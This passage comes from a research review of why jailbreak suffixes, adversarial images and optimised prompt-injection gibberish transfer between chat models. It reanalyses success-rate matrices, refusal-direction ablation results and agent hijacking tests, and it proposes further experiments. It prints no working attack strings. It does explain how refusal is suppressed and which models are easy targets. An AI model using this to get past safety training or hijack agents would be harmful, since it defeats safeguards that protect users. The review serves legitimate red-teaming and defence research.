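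Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an image gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about 10¹⁰⁴ values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many options, a search can find an image that jailbreaks eight models at once but not a ninth. The experiment that skipped the projector suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the inserted vectors also gave the search enormous freedom and still transferred.

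The projector can't be the whole explanation either. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon, which has no such projector. Chameleon converts each picture into 1,024 discrete tokens and reads them in the same stream as the text. The table shows success rates (%) on 80 harmful requests for attacks fitted to Chameleon-7B.

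| Attack | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Image | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Suffix fitted to 1 request | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Suffix fitted to 10 requests | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Suffix fitted to 20 requests | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The figures in the second row come from all six images that Rando and colleagues tried. On LLaVA-1.6, only one more request succeeded with the images than with no attack. Suffixes did better overall, but the one fitted to 20 requests did slightly worse on LLaVA-1.6 than no suffix.

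The image result is weaker evidence against the projector explanation than it looks. Rando and colleagues had to replace Chameleon's image tokenizer with a smooth approximation to get usable gradients. One version produced images that worked on 70% of requests through the approximation but on none when the same model processed them normally, so they could hardly have transferred to other models. The other version's images still had a success rate of 47.5% under normal processing, so their failure to transfer is more informative. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models, too, have dissimilar representations of images, but they did not test any model of this type.

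Text suffixes did transfer between the vision-language models that blocked image jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues fitted suffixes to eight pairs of these models, using 25 harmful requests and no images, and tried each suffix on 14 others. Every suffix worked on at least some targets, but success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 100%, so attacking through text makes transfer possible but does not make it likely. There was some sign that sharing a language model helped, so part of this transfer is between closely related models.

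One result of this experiment is hard to reconcile with the aligned-gradients view. The search fitted suffixes to lower the loss on a particular compliant reply, but some suffixes that worked on the target had a much higher loss on that reply than suffixes that failed. The target complied in different words. A suffix can evidently transfer without lowering this loss on the target, as long as the target also moves from refusing to complying.

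### Do models agree about nonsense?

Chat models behave alike on ordinary requests, but two models can agree on almost all text and still disagree on jailbreak suffixes, which aren't ordinary text. A common measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. Suppose the divergence between two models is 10, which is very large, on one text in a million and zero on the rest. Their average divergence is then only 0.00001, even though every jailbreak suffix could be among the texts on which they disagree.

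This view also risks being circular. Saying that a suffix transfers because both models respond to it in the same way comes close to restating that it transfers. The view explains something only if agreement between the models on other strange strings predicts which suffixes will transfer, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure this kind of agreement.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) took 100 three-token prompts, each found by a search to make GPT-2 produce a particular two-token toxic phrase, and gave them to GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the same phrase for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, unrelated models would agree on the first token far less often. But neither model had been trained to refuse, so the result concerns general language behaviour, not jailbreaks.

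Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled strings that have the same effect as a readable request. They fitted 100 of these strings to Vicuna-7B, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original request. The share of replies with the top rating was 71% on Vicuna-7B itself, 62% on GPT-4, 75% on Gemini Pro and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku. These results suggest that models from different companies often respond to the same garbled text in the same way.

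Much of the agreement may come from words that survived the garbling. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the original request, and the string for a question about ways to aerate soil still contained "aerate soil". Melamed and colleagues found that replacing random tokens harmed the garbled strings more than ordinary prompts, so the odd tokens matter to some extent. But they did not test how well the readable words would have worked alone. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. It also cites evidence that such prompts often take a different path through a model's layers than natural text does. Agreement on natural text may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the least readable suffixes.

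Transfer was also uneven among the Pythia models, which differ only in size and were trained on the same data in the same order. Garbled prompts fitted to a large model worked very well on smaller ones, but those fitted to a small model worked less well on larger ones. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions.

Together, these studies make it plausible that models agree on strange strings far more than they would by chance. They don't show that models also agree on strings with no readable content, or on whether to refuse or comply.

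### What behaviour reveals about internals

Whether shared behaviour is a real alternative to shared geometry depends on how far models can have one without the other. Mathematicians have a fairly complete answer for models that behave exactly alike. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about two such models that give every token the same probability after every text. If the activations and token vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, the final activations of one model equal those of the other multiplied by an invertible matrix. *All or None* (2024) notes that this form of the result also requires the two models to have the same width.

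Under these conditions, the final layers of two models that behave identically can therefore differ only by the matrix Q in the proof by Gupta and colleagues.

Real models are at best nearly identical in behaviour, and the theorem doesn't extend to them. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to relating their activations. Their construction moves clusters of activations together with the matching token vectors, so that each text keeps the same most likely token. If both models are very confident, they differ only in the tiny probabilities of the other tokens, so their outputs are almost the same. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that had comparable accuracy but substantially different representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

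Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed every possible case for a two-layer linear network and found that networks computing the same function can have almost any arrangement of activations. For example, they chose weights that put the activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs on the training data. Two networks with the same activations can also compute different outputs from them.

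*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives a guarantee that similar representations imply similar function. This seems to contradict the last finding because the two use "function" differently. The guarantee concerns what someone could extract from the activations, while Braun and colleagues consider what the network's own last layer does extract. Two chat models could both represent that a request is harmful, and only one might refuse it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of representational and functional similarity measures, concludes that one generally can't expect the two types to correlate.

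### Two meanings of shared geometry

The two ICLR papers of 2026 appear to disagree, but they use different tests of whether representations match. Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to shared representations rather than incidental flaws, and they compare which prompts lie near one another in each model. Gupta and colleagues hold that text attacks can succeed between models whose representations don't line up, and they mostly test whether the same coordinates mean the same thing in both models. Rotating one model's axes would destroy that correspondence without changing which prompts lie near one another.

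The rotated network in the proof matches the original perfectly by the first test but not at all by the second. Braun and colleagues show that this result can follow from a preference for small weights. The solutions to a task with the smallest weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs and differ only in the orientation of their axes. Developers commonly penalise large weights in training, so something like this may happen in larger models too.

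Gupta and colleagues report measurements that fit this view. For models from different developers, whose cosines were below 0.05, centered kernel alignment ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. So some pairs had nearly identical patterns of similarity but unrelated axes. But the high scores may be inflated, because the preprint's formula leaves out the centering step. Without that step, a large component common to all of a model's activations makes every number in its similarity grid roughly equal, and two such grids have a cosine near 1 regardless of what else the models represent.

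The refusal-direction view can also still hold if one model's activations are rotated relative to another's, because the refusal direction rotates with them and the suffix shifts activations along it by the same amount. A low cosine similarity between two models' refusal directions is therefore not evidence against that view.

There is still disagreement over whether similar patterns of distance between activations help a suffix transfer or merely accompany similar behaviour. The proof allows any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some axes and so changes which inputs are neighbours. Suppose three inputs have activations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. If another network stretches the first axis by four, the second moves to (4, 0) and the third becomes nearest to the first. Dividing the first output weight by four restores every output, so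 input-space attacks still transfer perfectly between the two networks, even though their neighbours differ.

On this account, transfer does not require two models to have similar distances between prompts, which fits the dissimilar pairs that Angell and colleagues found to share weaknesses. Their results for highly similar pairs and for distillation fit either view. One could test the two views by training a copy of a model to match its answers while penalising the copy for placing the same prompts close together as the original does, then trying the original's suffixes on the copy. If the suffixes worked as well as they do on an ordinary copy, similar behaviour would be the better explanation. If they worked much less well, even though the copy gave the same answers to ordinary requests, the arrangement of the representations would matter in its own right.

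## Does similarity between models matter once the target's weakness is counted?

On the weak-targets view, jailbreak suffixes transfer less often than their reputation suggests, and when they do, it is mostly because the target is poorly defended. If that is right, a suffix from a model similar to the target should transfer no better than a suffix from a dissimilar one.

### Later tests often found little transfer

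In 2024, Meade and colleagues tried suffixes across 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent, although Ball and colleagues later called it empirically well established. Models trained for safety with preference optimisation were extremely hard to jailbreak, while those that had learned to refuse only by imitation were much less robust.

A more recent test covers stronger models and a different kind of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent that reads it will obey. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) surrounded such instructions with gibberish optimised against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the same text on seven other models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action,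 such as sending an email, so the result didn't depend on a judge's reading of the reply.

On Qwen3-4B itself, text fitted to a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and text fitted to many tasks succeeded 47.5%. The rates ranged from 22% to 36% on three larger Qwen3 models and were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 1.9% for the single-task text and 7.7% for the text fitted to many tasks.

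Hofer and colleagues conclude that the gap depends more on model family than on size, since success fell only slightly between the Qwen models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. They also cite a 2026 public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

The weak-targets view can explain the same numbers. The larger Qwen models are related to the source, but they may also be easier to hijack than GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also tried a method that could query GPT-5 and revise its attacks, and it still succeeded less than 5% of the time, so GPT-5 resists both attacks made for it and attacks made for other models. They suggest that Gemini's 7.7% may reflect more exploitable structure shared with Qwen, but Gemini could also be less resistant.

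The drop in success rate from the source model to its relatives is also hard to interpret, because Hofer and colleagues kept only text that had worked at least once on the source, Qwen3-4B. This selection raises the source's success rate more than the others'. Some hidden instructions also work without gibberish. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction worked about a quarter of the time in a simulated messaging workspace and about a fifth of the time in a banking one. And an agent that obeys a planted instruction may not have overcome any reluctance to do harm, so the test is better evidence about whether optimised gibberish transfers than about refusal.

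To separate family from weakness, a test needs many sources and many targets.

### Nineteen sources and nineteen targets

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) published a large matrix of this kind in *AnchorRep*, alongside a proposed defence. They fitted suffixes to each of 19 open chat models, one for each of 100 harmful prompts, and tried every model's suffixes on every other model. Most of the models have 6 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. An automated pipeline judged the replies and counted garbled ones as failures.

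The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the sources and six of the targets. An asterisk marks a model attacked with its own suffixes.

| Source | NeuralChat | Starling | OpenChat | Hermes-2 | Qwen | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | 76 | 75* | 73 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenChat | 70 | 78 | 77* | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | 72 | 53 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3 | 73 | 35 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1* |
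| Qwen | 69 | 45 | 49 | 8 | 54* | 1 |
| Phi-2 | 60 | 35 | 28 | 13 | 4 | 0 |

Success rates vary far more between targets than between sources. On NeuralChat, between 60% and 82% of the suffixes from each of the 18 other sources worked. No more than 1% from any source worked on Llama-3, even when the suffixes came from Llama-3 itself.

Averaging each column over the other sources gives a rough measure of how weak a target is. Wertheizer and colleagues don't report these averages or the variance shares discussed below. Both come from simple arithmetic on their matrix, which has 341 usable cells, excluding the direct attacks and one missing entry.

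| Target | Other models' suffixes (average) | Its own suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 73 | 81 |
| Zephyr | 56 | 65 |
| Starling | 48 | 75 |
| OpenChat | 44 | 77 |
| StableLM | 30 | 50 |
| Mistral | 29 | 69 |
| Orca-2 | 25 | 35 |
| Solar | 18 | 42 |
| Falcon | 16 | 39 |
| Yi | 14 | 67 |
| Vicuna | 14 | 17 |
| Hermes-2 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 39 |
| Qwen | 4 | 54 |
| Baichuan2 | 4 | 0 |
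| Gemma | 2 | 17 |
| Llama-3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Llama-2 | 0.2 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 0 | 0 |

### The share of the variation that belongs to the target

To see how much of the variation the target accounts for, replace every cell with the average for its column and compare the spread that remains with the original spread:

share = sum of (column average − overall average)² / sum of (cell − overall average)²,

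where both sums run over all the cells.

Suppose two sources succeed 70% and 74% of the time on one target, and 0% and 4% on another. The overall average is 37%. The squared distances from it are 1,089, 1,369, 1,369 and 1,089, for a total of 4,916. The target averages are 72% and 2%, each 35 points from 37%, so replacing each rate with its target's average gives a total of 4 × 1,225 = 4,900. The target therefore accounts for 4,900/4,916, or 99.7%, of the variation. The same calculation with the source averages, 35% and 39%, gives the source 0.3%.

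For the real matrix, the targets account for about 142,400 of the total of about 151,500, or 94%. The sources account for about 1%. The remaining 5% includes everything else, such as any tendency of particular pairs to work well together.

If every attempt were an independent draw at the target's average rate, chance would account for nearly half of the 6% that the targets leave unexplained. Each cell's rate comes from only 100 prompts, so it would move by a few points if someone repeated the test with new prompts.

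This strongly supports the weak-targets view, but the 94% partly reflects the choice of targets in the matrix. They range from almost immune to almost undefended, so differences between sources look small by comparison. Among Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, whose averages are within 12 points of one another, the target's share is only about 25%. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Phi-2 have success rates so close to zero that no source could stand out. The 94% is a good reason to consider the target first when predicting whether an attack will succeed, but the source may still matter.

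The suffixes may also be weaker than they could have been. Those optimized on Vicuna worked on Vicuna only 17% of the time in the matrix, while another implementation of the same search reached 86% in a separate test by Wertheizer and colleagues. Suffixes that barely work on their own source model are weak evidence of how much the source contributes to transfer, so its measured contribution might be larger with better-fitted suffixes.

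### Did the weak targets need a suffix at all?

The matrix doesn't subtract baseline compliance. If NeuralChat would answer 65% of the prompts without a suffix, its column mostly reflects NeuralChat's own weakness rather than the effect of the suffixes.

Suffixes that failed on their own source models give a strong hint that this is happening. Those fitted to Phi-2, Baichuan2 and Llama-3 worked 0%, 0% and 1% of the time on their source models, but 60%, 73% and 73% of the time on NeuralChat. The more likely explanation is that NeuralChat would often have complied with the request without a suffix, although the suffixes might contain something that their source models resist and NeuralChat does not.

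Low rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Phi-2 scored exactly zero against all 19 sets of suffixes. It may refuse reliably, but the pipeline counts garbled replies as failed jailbreaks, so a model that answered a strange prompt with nonsense would get the same score.

Wertheizer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved suffixes between prompts. Some prompts, like some models, are easy for almost any suffix. They tested 15 suffixes, fitted to five different models, on Mistral-7B, and paired each suffix with 29 prompts it had not been fitted to. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time. The subject of the original request hardly mattered. Suffixes fitted to cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about other illegal acts and 100% of requests for misinformation. Suffixes from most other categories also did best on misinformation.

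Poorly optimised suffixes transferred across prompts at least as well as well-optimised ones. Suffixes that ended their search with a high loss worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. In another test on Mistral, suffixes from a search stopped almost immediately worked on 30% of new prompts, compared with 36% for suffixes from a search fifty times as long. That is a difference of five successes, with about 80 attempts in each group.

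Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that a short search finds a broad direction that leads to compliance, and that a longer one adds details that help only with the original prompt. That would fit the late decline in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw. But an almost unoptimised suffix is close to random text. Without a comparison with random text or no text, Mistral's tendency to answer anyway explains the result just as well. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, the rate for new prompts was below 1%. Wertheizer and colleagues themselves attribute suffixes that work on many prompts to insufficient safety training.

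### A correlation that changes sign

The same study contains what looks like strong evidence for the similar-representations view. Wertheizer and colleagues measured how similarly the models represent harmful prompts at a middle layer, and compared this with how well suffixes transferred between them. They used four measures:

- centered kernel alignment, as described earlier
- relational similarity, which checks whether two models rank pairs of prompts in the same order of distance
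- variance explained, which is how well a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's
- distance ratio, which compares how clearly the two models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with transfer, for pairs within a family and pairs across families.

| Measure | Within families | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment | +0.91 | −0.34 |
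| Relational similarity | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Suffixes transfer more successfully between more similar models within a family, but across families the relation reverses on every measure. This reversal would be odd if similarity helped suffixes transfer.

Differences in the targets' weakness can explain both signs. The correlations cover 13 models in three groups: six built on Mistral, five in a Llama group, and a pair, Qwen and Yi. The Mistral group contains the four weakest targets in the matrix.

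The Llama group's representations are similar to those of Qwen and Yi, with relational similarities of 0.72 to 0.84. All seven models resist other models' suffixes fairly well, and the average success rate between the two groups is about 8%. The Mistral models' representations are very different from those of all seven, with similarities of 0.08 to 0.14, but the average success rate between them and the seven is about 27%. Suffixes transfer more often within the dissimilar pairs because each pair includes a Mistral model, and most of the Mistral models are easy targets.

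That 27% combines transfer in both directions. Suffixes from the Llama group, Qwen and Yi worked on the Mistral models 44% of the time, but suffixes from the Mistral models worked on those seven models 10% of the time. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the 34-point gap.

### What is left of the +0.91

The positive correlation within families has a related problem. It rests on 26 pairs: 15 among the Mistral models, 10 in the Llama group, and Qwen with Yi. Transfer, averaged over both directions, ranges from about 30% to 76% in the Mistral pairs and never exceeds 19% in the other 11. The Mistral models are also the most similar to one another, with kernel alignment scores that all round to 1.00. Scores in the Llama group go as low as 0.92, and the score for Qwen and Yi is 0.95.

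If the Mistral pairs rank above the other 11 on both similarity and transfer, the rank correlation would average 0.73 even if the order within each group were random. So most of the +0.91 correlation could come from one weakly defended family whose members happen to have very similar representations.

Solar is an example of the same thing inside the Mistral group. Its relational similarity to the other five models is about 0.8, while they score at least 0.95 with one another. Pairs that include Solar also have some of the lowest transfer rates in the group, as the similar-representations view predicts, but the rates are low because Solar is a harder target. Suffixes from the other five models worked on Solar only 22% of the time. Solar's own suffixes worked on those models 51% of the time, about the same as the 50% average for all sources on those targets.

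In the Llama group, the rank correlation between relational similarity and transfer is only about 0.3 across the ten pairs, which could easily arise by chance with so few pairs. The most similar pair is Llama-2 and Vicuna, at 0.93. Llama-2's suffixes worked on Vicuna 8% of the time, below the 14% average for all sources, and Vicuna's worked on Llama-2 1% of the time.

The choice of models also raised the correlation. Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, another Mistral model, and report a correlation of +0.78 when it is included. They say that its suffixes work well on related models while those models' suffixes work badly on it, and that this asymmetry adds noise. But other pairs they kept are just as lopsided. For example, Solar's suffixes worked on NeuralChat 74% of the time, while NeuralChat's worked on Solar 18% of the time.

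Hermes-2 is arguably the most informative model in the set, because it is a fairly resistant member of a weak family. Its relational similarity to most of the other models in its family is above 0.95. If similarity helped, suffixes from its family should work on it more often than suffixes from other models. The success rates are almost identical, at 13.0% for suffixes from its family and 13.2% for the others.

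As in the study by Angell and colleagues, the pairs are not independent. Each Mistral model appears in five of the 26, so one unusually weak model raises all five. Wertheizer and colleagues also defined families partly by similarity. They placed Baichuan2 in the Llama group because its representations resemble those of the Llama models, although it is not derived from Llama. They left out Gemma and DeepSeek because those models' representations did not match any group closely enough.

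The matrix suggests that similarity can correlate strongly with raw success rates without having much effect on them. None of this overturns the results of Angell and colleagues, because weak targets don't inflate their main measure.

### What weakness leaves unexplained

Starling and OpenChat are the clearest exception to the weak-targets view. OpenChat's suffixes worked on Starling 78% of the time, 30 points above the average for other models' suffixes on Starling and slightly above the rate for Starling's own. Starling's suffixes worked on OpenChat 73% of the time, against an average of 44%. These two results, out of 341, account for about a fifth of the variation that target identity doesn't explain. The relational similarity of the two models rounds to 1.00, and the two have the same published similarity to each of the other models, so one is presumably a lightly retrained copy of the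 other.

Other related models gain much less. On the seven Mistral models (including Hermes-2), suffixes from within the family did about 4 points better than suffixes from outside it, or about 3 points better without the Starling and OpenChat pair. In the Llama group, suffixes from within the family did about 1 point worse. Differences this small could easily be measurement error, since another table in the same study lists rates for Mistral as a target that are up to 11 points higher than in the matrix for the same sources.

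A model is perfectly similar to itself, so its own suffixes make a useful comparison. On average, they succeeded about 19 percentage points more often than suffixes borrowed from other models. The gap was widest for Yi, where its own suffixes worked 67% of the time and borrowed ones 14%, and for Qwen, where the rates were 54% and 4%. Both models are about as easy to break with their own suffixes as Zephyr, at 65%, but borrowed suffixes worked on Zephyr 56% of the time. Weakness to a model's own suffixes is therefore different from weakness to borrowed ones. A high baseline might explain Zephyr's results, but it can't explain the large gap for Qwen.

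These comparisons suggest that similarity has a large effect only when two models are almost the same. A suffix keeps its full strength on a near-copy of its source but loses most of its advantage on a model that only shares a base. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit for images that jailbreak vision-language models. The larger Qwen3 models may be an exception, since they were vulnerable to text fitted to a much smaller relative. But that test had only one source model, so we can't tell whether text from an unrelated source would have worked equally well.

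### Weakness may itself be geometric

A defender of the geometric views can accept most of this and reply that weakness needs an explanation too. On the refusal-direction view, a target is weak if its harmful prompts start only a little way along the refusal direction, or if unusual text easily pushes them back. For example, if harmful prompts sit at 2 along this direction in one target and at 10 in another, and both targets comply below 1, then a suffix that pushes prompts back by 3 in both jailbreaks only the first. The suffix comes from the same source in both cases, so the difference in outcome is due to the targets' geometry.

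The reply is reasonable, and the regressions by Ball and colleagues support part of it. But it accounts only for the target's fragility, not for the match between source and target models that the three geometric views of transfer require.

Shared geometry could still play a role if all chat models have enough in common that a suffix fitted to any one of them affects every other model a little, and this small effect is enough to jailbreak the weak ones. Comparing sources would not reveal this, because they would all share the relevant feature. A better test would compare fitted suffixes with random strings of the same length. If the random strings break NeuralChat as often as suffixes from Llama-3 do, then fitting the suffixes contributes nothing that needs explaining. If the fitted suffixes do clearly better, then even unrelated models must share something that the suffix search can find.

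### A design that could separate the two

A better experiment would add the controls the matrix lacks. It would give each target every prompt alone, with random text, and with each source's suffixes. It would exclude targets that comply with nearly everything or nearly nothing, because similarity could hardly change how often they comply.

The remaining results could then go into a regression of the kind that Ball and colleagues used:

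log-odds of success = constant + source effect + target effect + c × similarity.

The target effect accounts for how weak each target is, and the source effect for how good each source's suffixes are in general. The coefficient c then measures only whether a pair does better than those two effects predict. It should be close to zero if the weak-targets view is right, and clearly positive if the similar-representations view is right.

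A rough version of the same adjustment, using raw percentages, subtracts the source's and target's averages from the observed rate and adds back the overall average of 21. For OpenChat's suffixes on Starling, this gives 78 − 21 − 48 + 21 = 30, a large surplus. For Llama-2's suffixes on Vicuna, it gives 8 − 24 − 14 + 21 = −9, so this similar pair did worse than expected.

A significance test should shuffle whole models, keeping each model's results together, because the same model appears in many pairs. Recording which prompts each suffix breaks would also help. Two sources can each succeed on 40 out of 100 prompts with no overlap, and the matrix would look the same if they had succeeded on the same 40.

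An intervention would be even more convincing. Researchers could take two unrelated base models and give copies of each different amounts of safety training, producing weak and strong versions of both. They would then pick a version of each base, matched on baseline compliance and on how easy they are to jailbreak directly, and attack both with suffixes fitted to another copy of the first base. If only weakness matters, the suffixes should work equally well on both. If they work better on the version that shares their source model's base, family matters independently of weakness, and the researchers could then test whether the advantage grows as the source and target representations become more alike.

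## Does a suffix act on something that different models share?

Suffixes from OpenChat worked on Starling far more often than Starling's vulnerability to suffixes alone would predict, so at least some pairs of models share something that a suffix can exploit. On the refusal-direction view, they share a feature that controls refusal. This can explain transfer only if the target has a feature that controls refusal as the source's refusal direction does, and the same text shifts these features in both models. Researchers have begun to compare refusal features across models, but almost none have checked whether the same suffix shifts both.

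### Rebuilding one model's refusal direction in another

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 models, but they computed each one separately, and comparing the directions' coordinates means little when the models are unrelated. To compare two such models, one can instead describe each direction as a mixture of concepts that both models represent.

Take the two-number model whose refusal direction is (4, 3), and suppose that it represents warnings along (1, 0) and legal language along (0, 1). Its refusal direction is then four parts warnings and three parts legal language. In the copy rotated by a quarter turn, warnings lie along (0, 1) and legal language along (−1, 0). The same mixture gives

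4 × (0, 1) + 3 × (−1, 0) = (−3, 4),

which is the copy's own refusal direction, even though its cosine with (4, 3) is zero.

In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) applied this idea to eight pairs of models, using 20 concepts including mathematics, grammar and legal language. Six of the pairs combined different sizes of Qwen3-VL and Ministral 3. In each pair, the rebuilt direction controlled refusal in the second model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 92–99% to 0–14%, with little change in scores on mathematics and coding. On the pair with the weakest result, removing a random direction lowered refusals by only 2 percentage points, and removing a direction rebuilt from a mathematics mixture didn't lower them at all.

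The choice of concepts makes this result weaker evidence. One of the 20 contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, another contrasts compliant answers with refusals, and a third contrasts stock refusals with blunt demands. The first is almost a refusal direction by definition, so the mixture's ingredients included something close to the second model's own refusal direction, although Cristofano describes the procedure as using no harmful prompts or refusal examples on that model. A mixture that relied mainly on those three concepts would have worked regardless of how the two models arranged the other 17. Repeating the test without the three would show whether the result depends on them, but none of the reported controls does this.

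Even if the result holds, it shows only that two refusal directions correspond after a mapping, and computing that mapping required access to the internals of both models. The second model receives only the suffix's text, without the mapping. In the example, a suffix that shifts the first model's activation by (−4, −3) moves it directly opposite to the refusal direction. To have the same effect on a second model with the copy's directions, the suffix would have to shift its activation by (3, −4). If it shifted the activation by (1, 1) instead, the activation along the refusal direction would rise slightly. Two models' directions could correspond for all 20 concepts, and the models could still react differently to a meaningless string, because neither learned those concepts from such strings.

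### One refusal direction or several

A model may have more than one refusal direction, although the phrase "the refusal direction" implies only one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to declining questions that were incomplete or that treated the model as a person. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

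Yet adding any of the directions made a model refuse, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, directions from questions that treated the model as a person produced replies stressing that it was not human. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. Part of this uniformity may be a ceiling effect. At the strengths used in their main results, most directions made the models refuse at least 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves little room for differences.

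Removing directions separated them much more clearly. The table gives the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One computed from all 11 kinds together | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the same study's claim that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse. In the full results, removing that direction changed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma. However, the combined direction has a large advantage on Llama and Gemma, and a simple calculation shows how that advantage could arise.

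Suppose each of the 11 directions has length 1 and is the sum of a common part and a private part, with the common part and all the private parts at right angles to one another. If the cosine between any two directions is 0.5, the common part has length √0.5, or about 0.71. If an activation lies entirely along the common part, removing one of the 11 directions halves its component along that part, which may leave enough for the model to refuse. Removing the average of all 11 takes away eleven twelfths of that component, because the private parts mostly cancel in the average. The choice of direction matters less when adding one, since a long enough step along any of the 11 also moves the activation a long way along the common part.

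Joad and colleagues found signs of such a structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation with a few features from a very large set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were specific to particular subjects or styles.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger overlap between the directions for two very different kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, one asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a retrained version of each. At the layer where the two refusal directions aligned best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

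The study also reports that a common direction captures 0.92 to 0.95 of each refusal direction. These figures are higher than the cosines between the refusal directions, but they follow from them. The common direction lies halfway between the two refusal directions, so each figure is the cosine of half the angle between them, which would be 0.71 even if they were at right angles.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Features specific to one type of refusal appeared mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it afterwards.

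If so, a suffix that suppresses the common part should do more than make the model comply with harmful requests. Adding it to a question about a person who doesn't exist should make the model more likely to invent an answer than to admit ignorance. Testing this would be an easy way to find out which part of refusal a suffix acts on.

For plain harmful requests, a single direction seems to be a fair summary. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed a refusal direction for each of several tasks, such as rephrasing or translating a text. In three models, the best single direction captured between 73.5% and 79.7% of the set of directions for harmful requests. (The percentages describe how well one arrow summarises the others, not how many refusals it causes. Eleven directions with cosines of 0.5 would score about 55% on a measure of this kind.)

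Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, was less uniform than refusal of harmful requests. The best single direction captured 46.9% of the over-refusal directions on Llama 3.1 8B, but 74.6% on Qwen2.5 7B and 67.3% on Gemma 3 4B, so the contrast with harmful requests is large only on Llama. Most suffix experiments use direct harmful requests, where one direction works best, so their results may not extend to harmful text embedded in another task.

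Recognising harm is also distinct from refusing. *HARC* (2026) measures the two separately and finds that jailbreaks differ in which they suppress. A well-known role-play prompt lowered the refusal reading but not the harmfulness reading. An attack that automatically rewrites the request did the opposite, and one that hides the request in computer code lowered both. None of these attacks is a suffix, but the search for a suffix rewards only compliance, regardless of how the suffix achieves it.

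If several directions control refusal, partial transfer would be easy to explain. Suppose the source's and target's refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5 after one model's activation space is mapped onto the other's. A suffix that pushes an activation back by 4 along the source's direction then pushes it back by only 2 along the target's, even if both models respond to the text in the same way. The suffix would work on a target that complies after a push of 1, but not on one that needs a push of 3. A suffix that acts on what the directions share should therefore transfer better than one that exploits something specific to how the source refuses certain requests, such as those about hacking.

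It would also mean that a measurement along one direction misses some of what a suffix does. This may be partly why Ball and colleagues' three measurements explained so little about success on Llama 3.2, though a single direction could also predict success poorly there just because successes were rare.

### How a suffix draws attention away from the request

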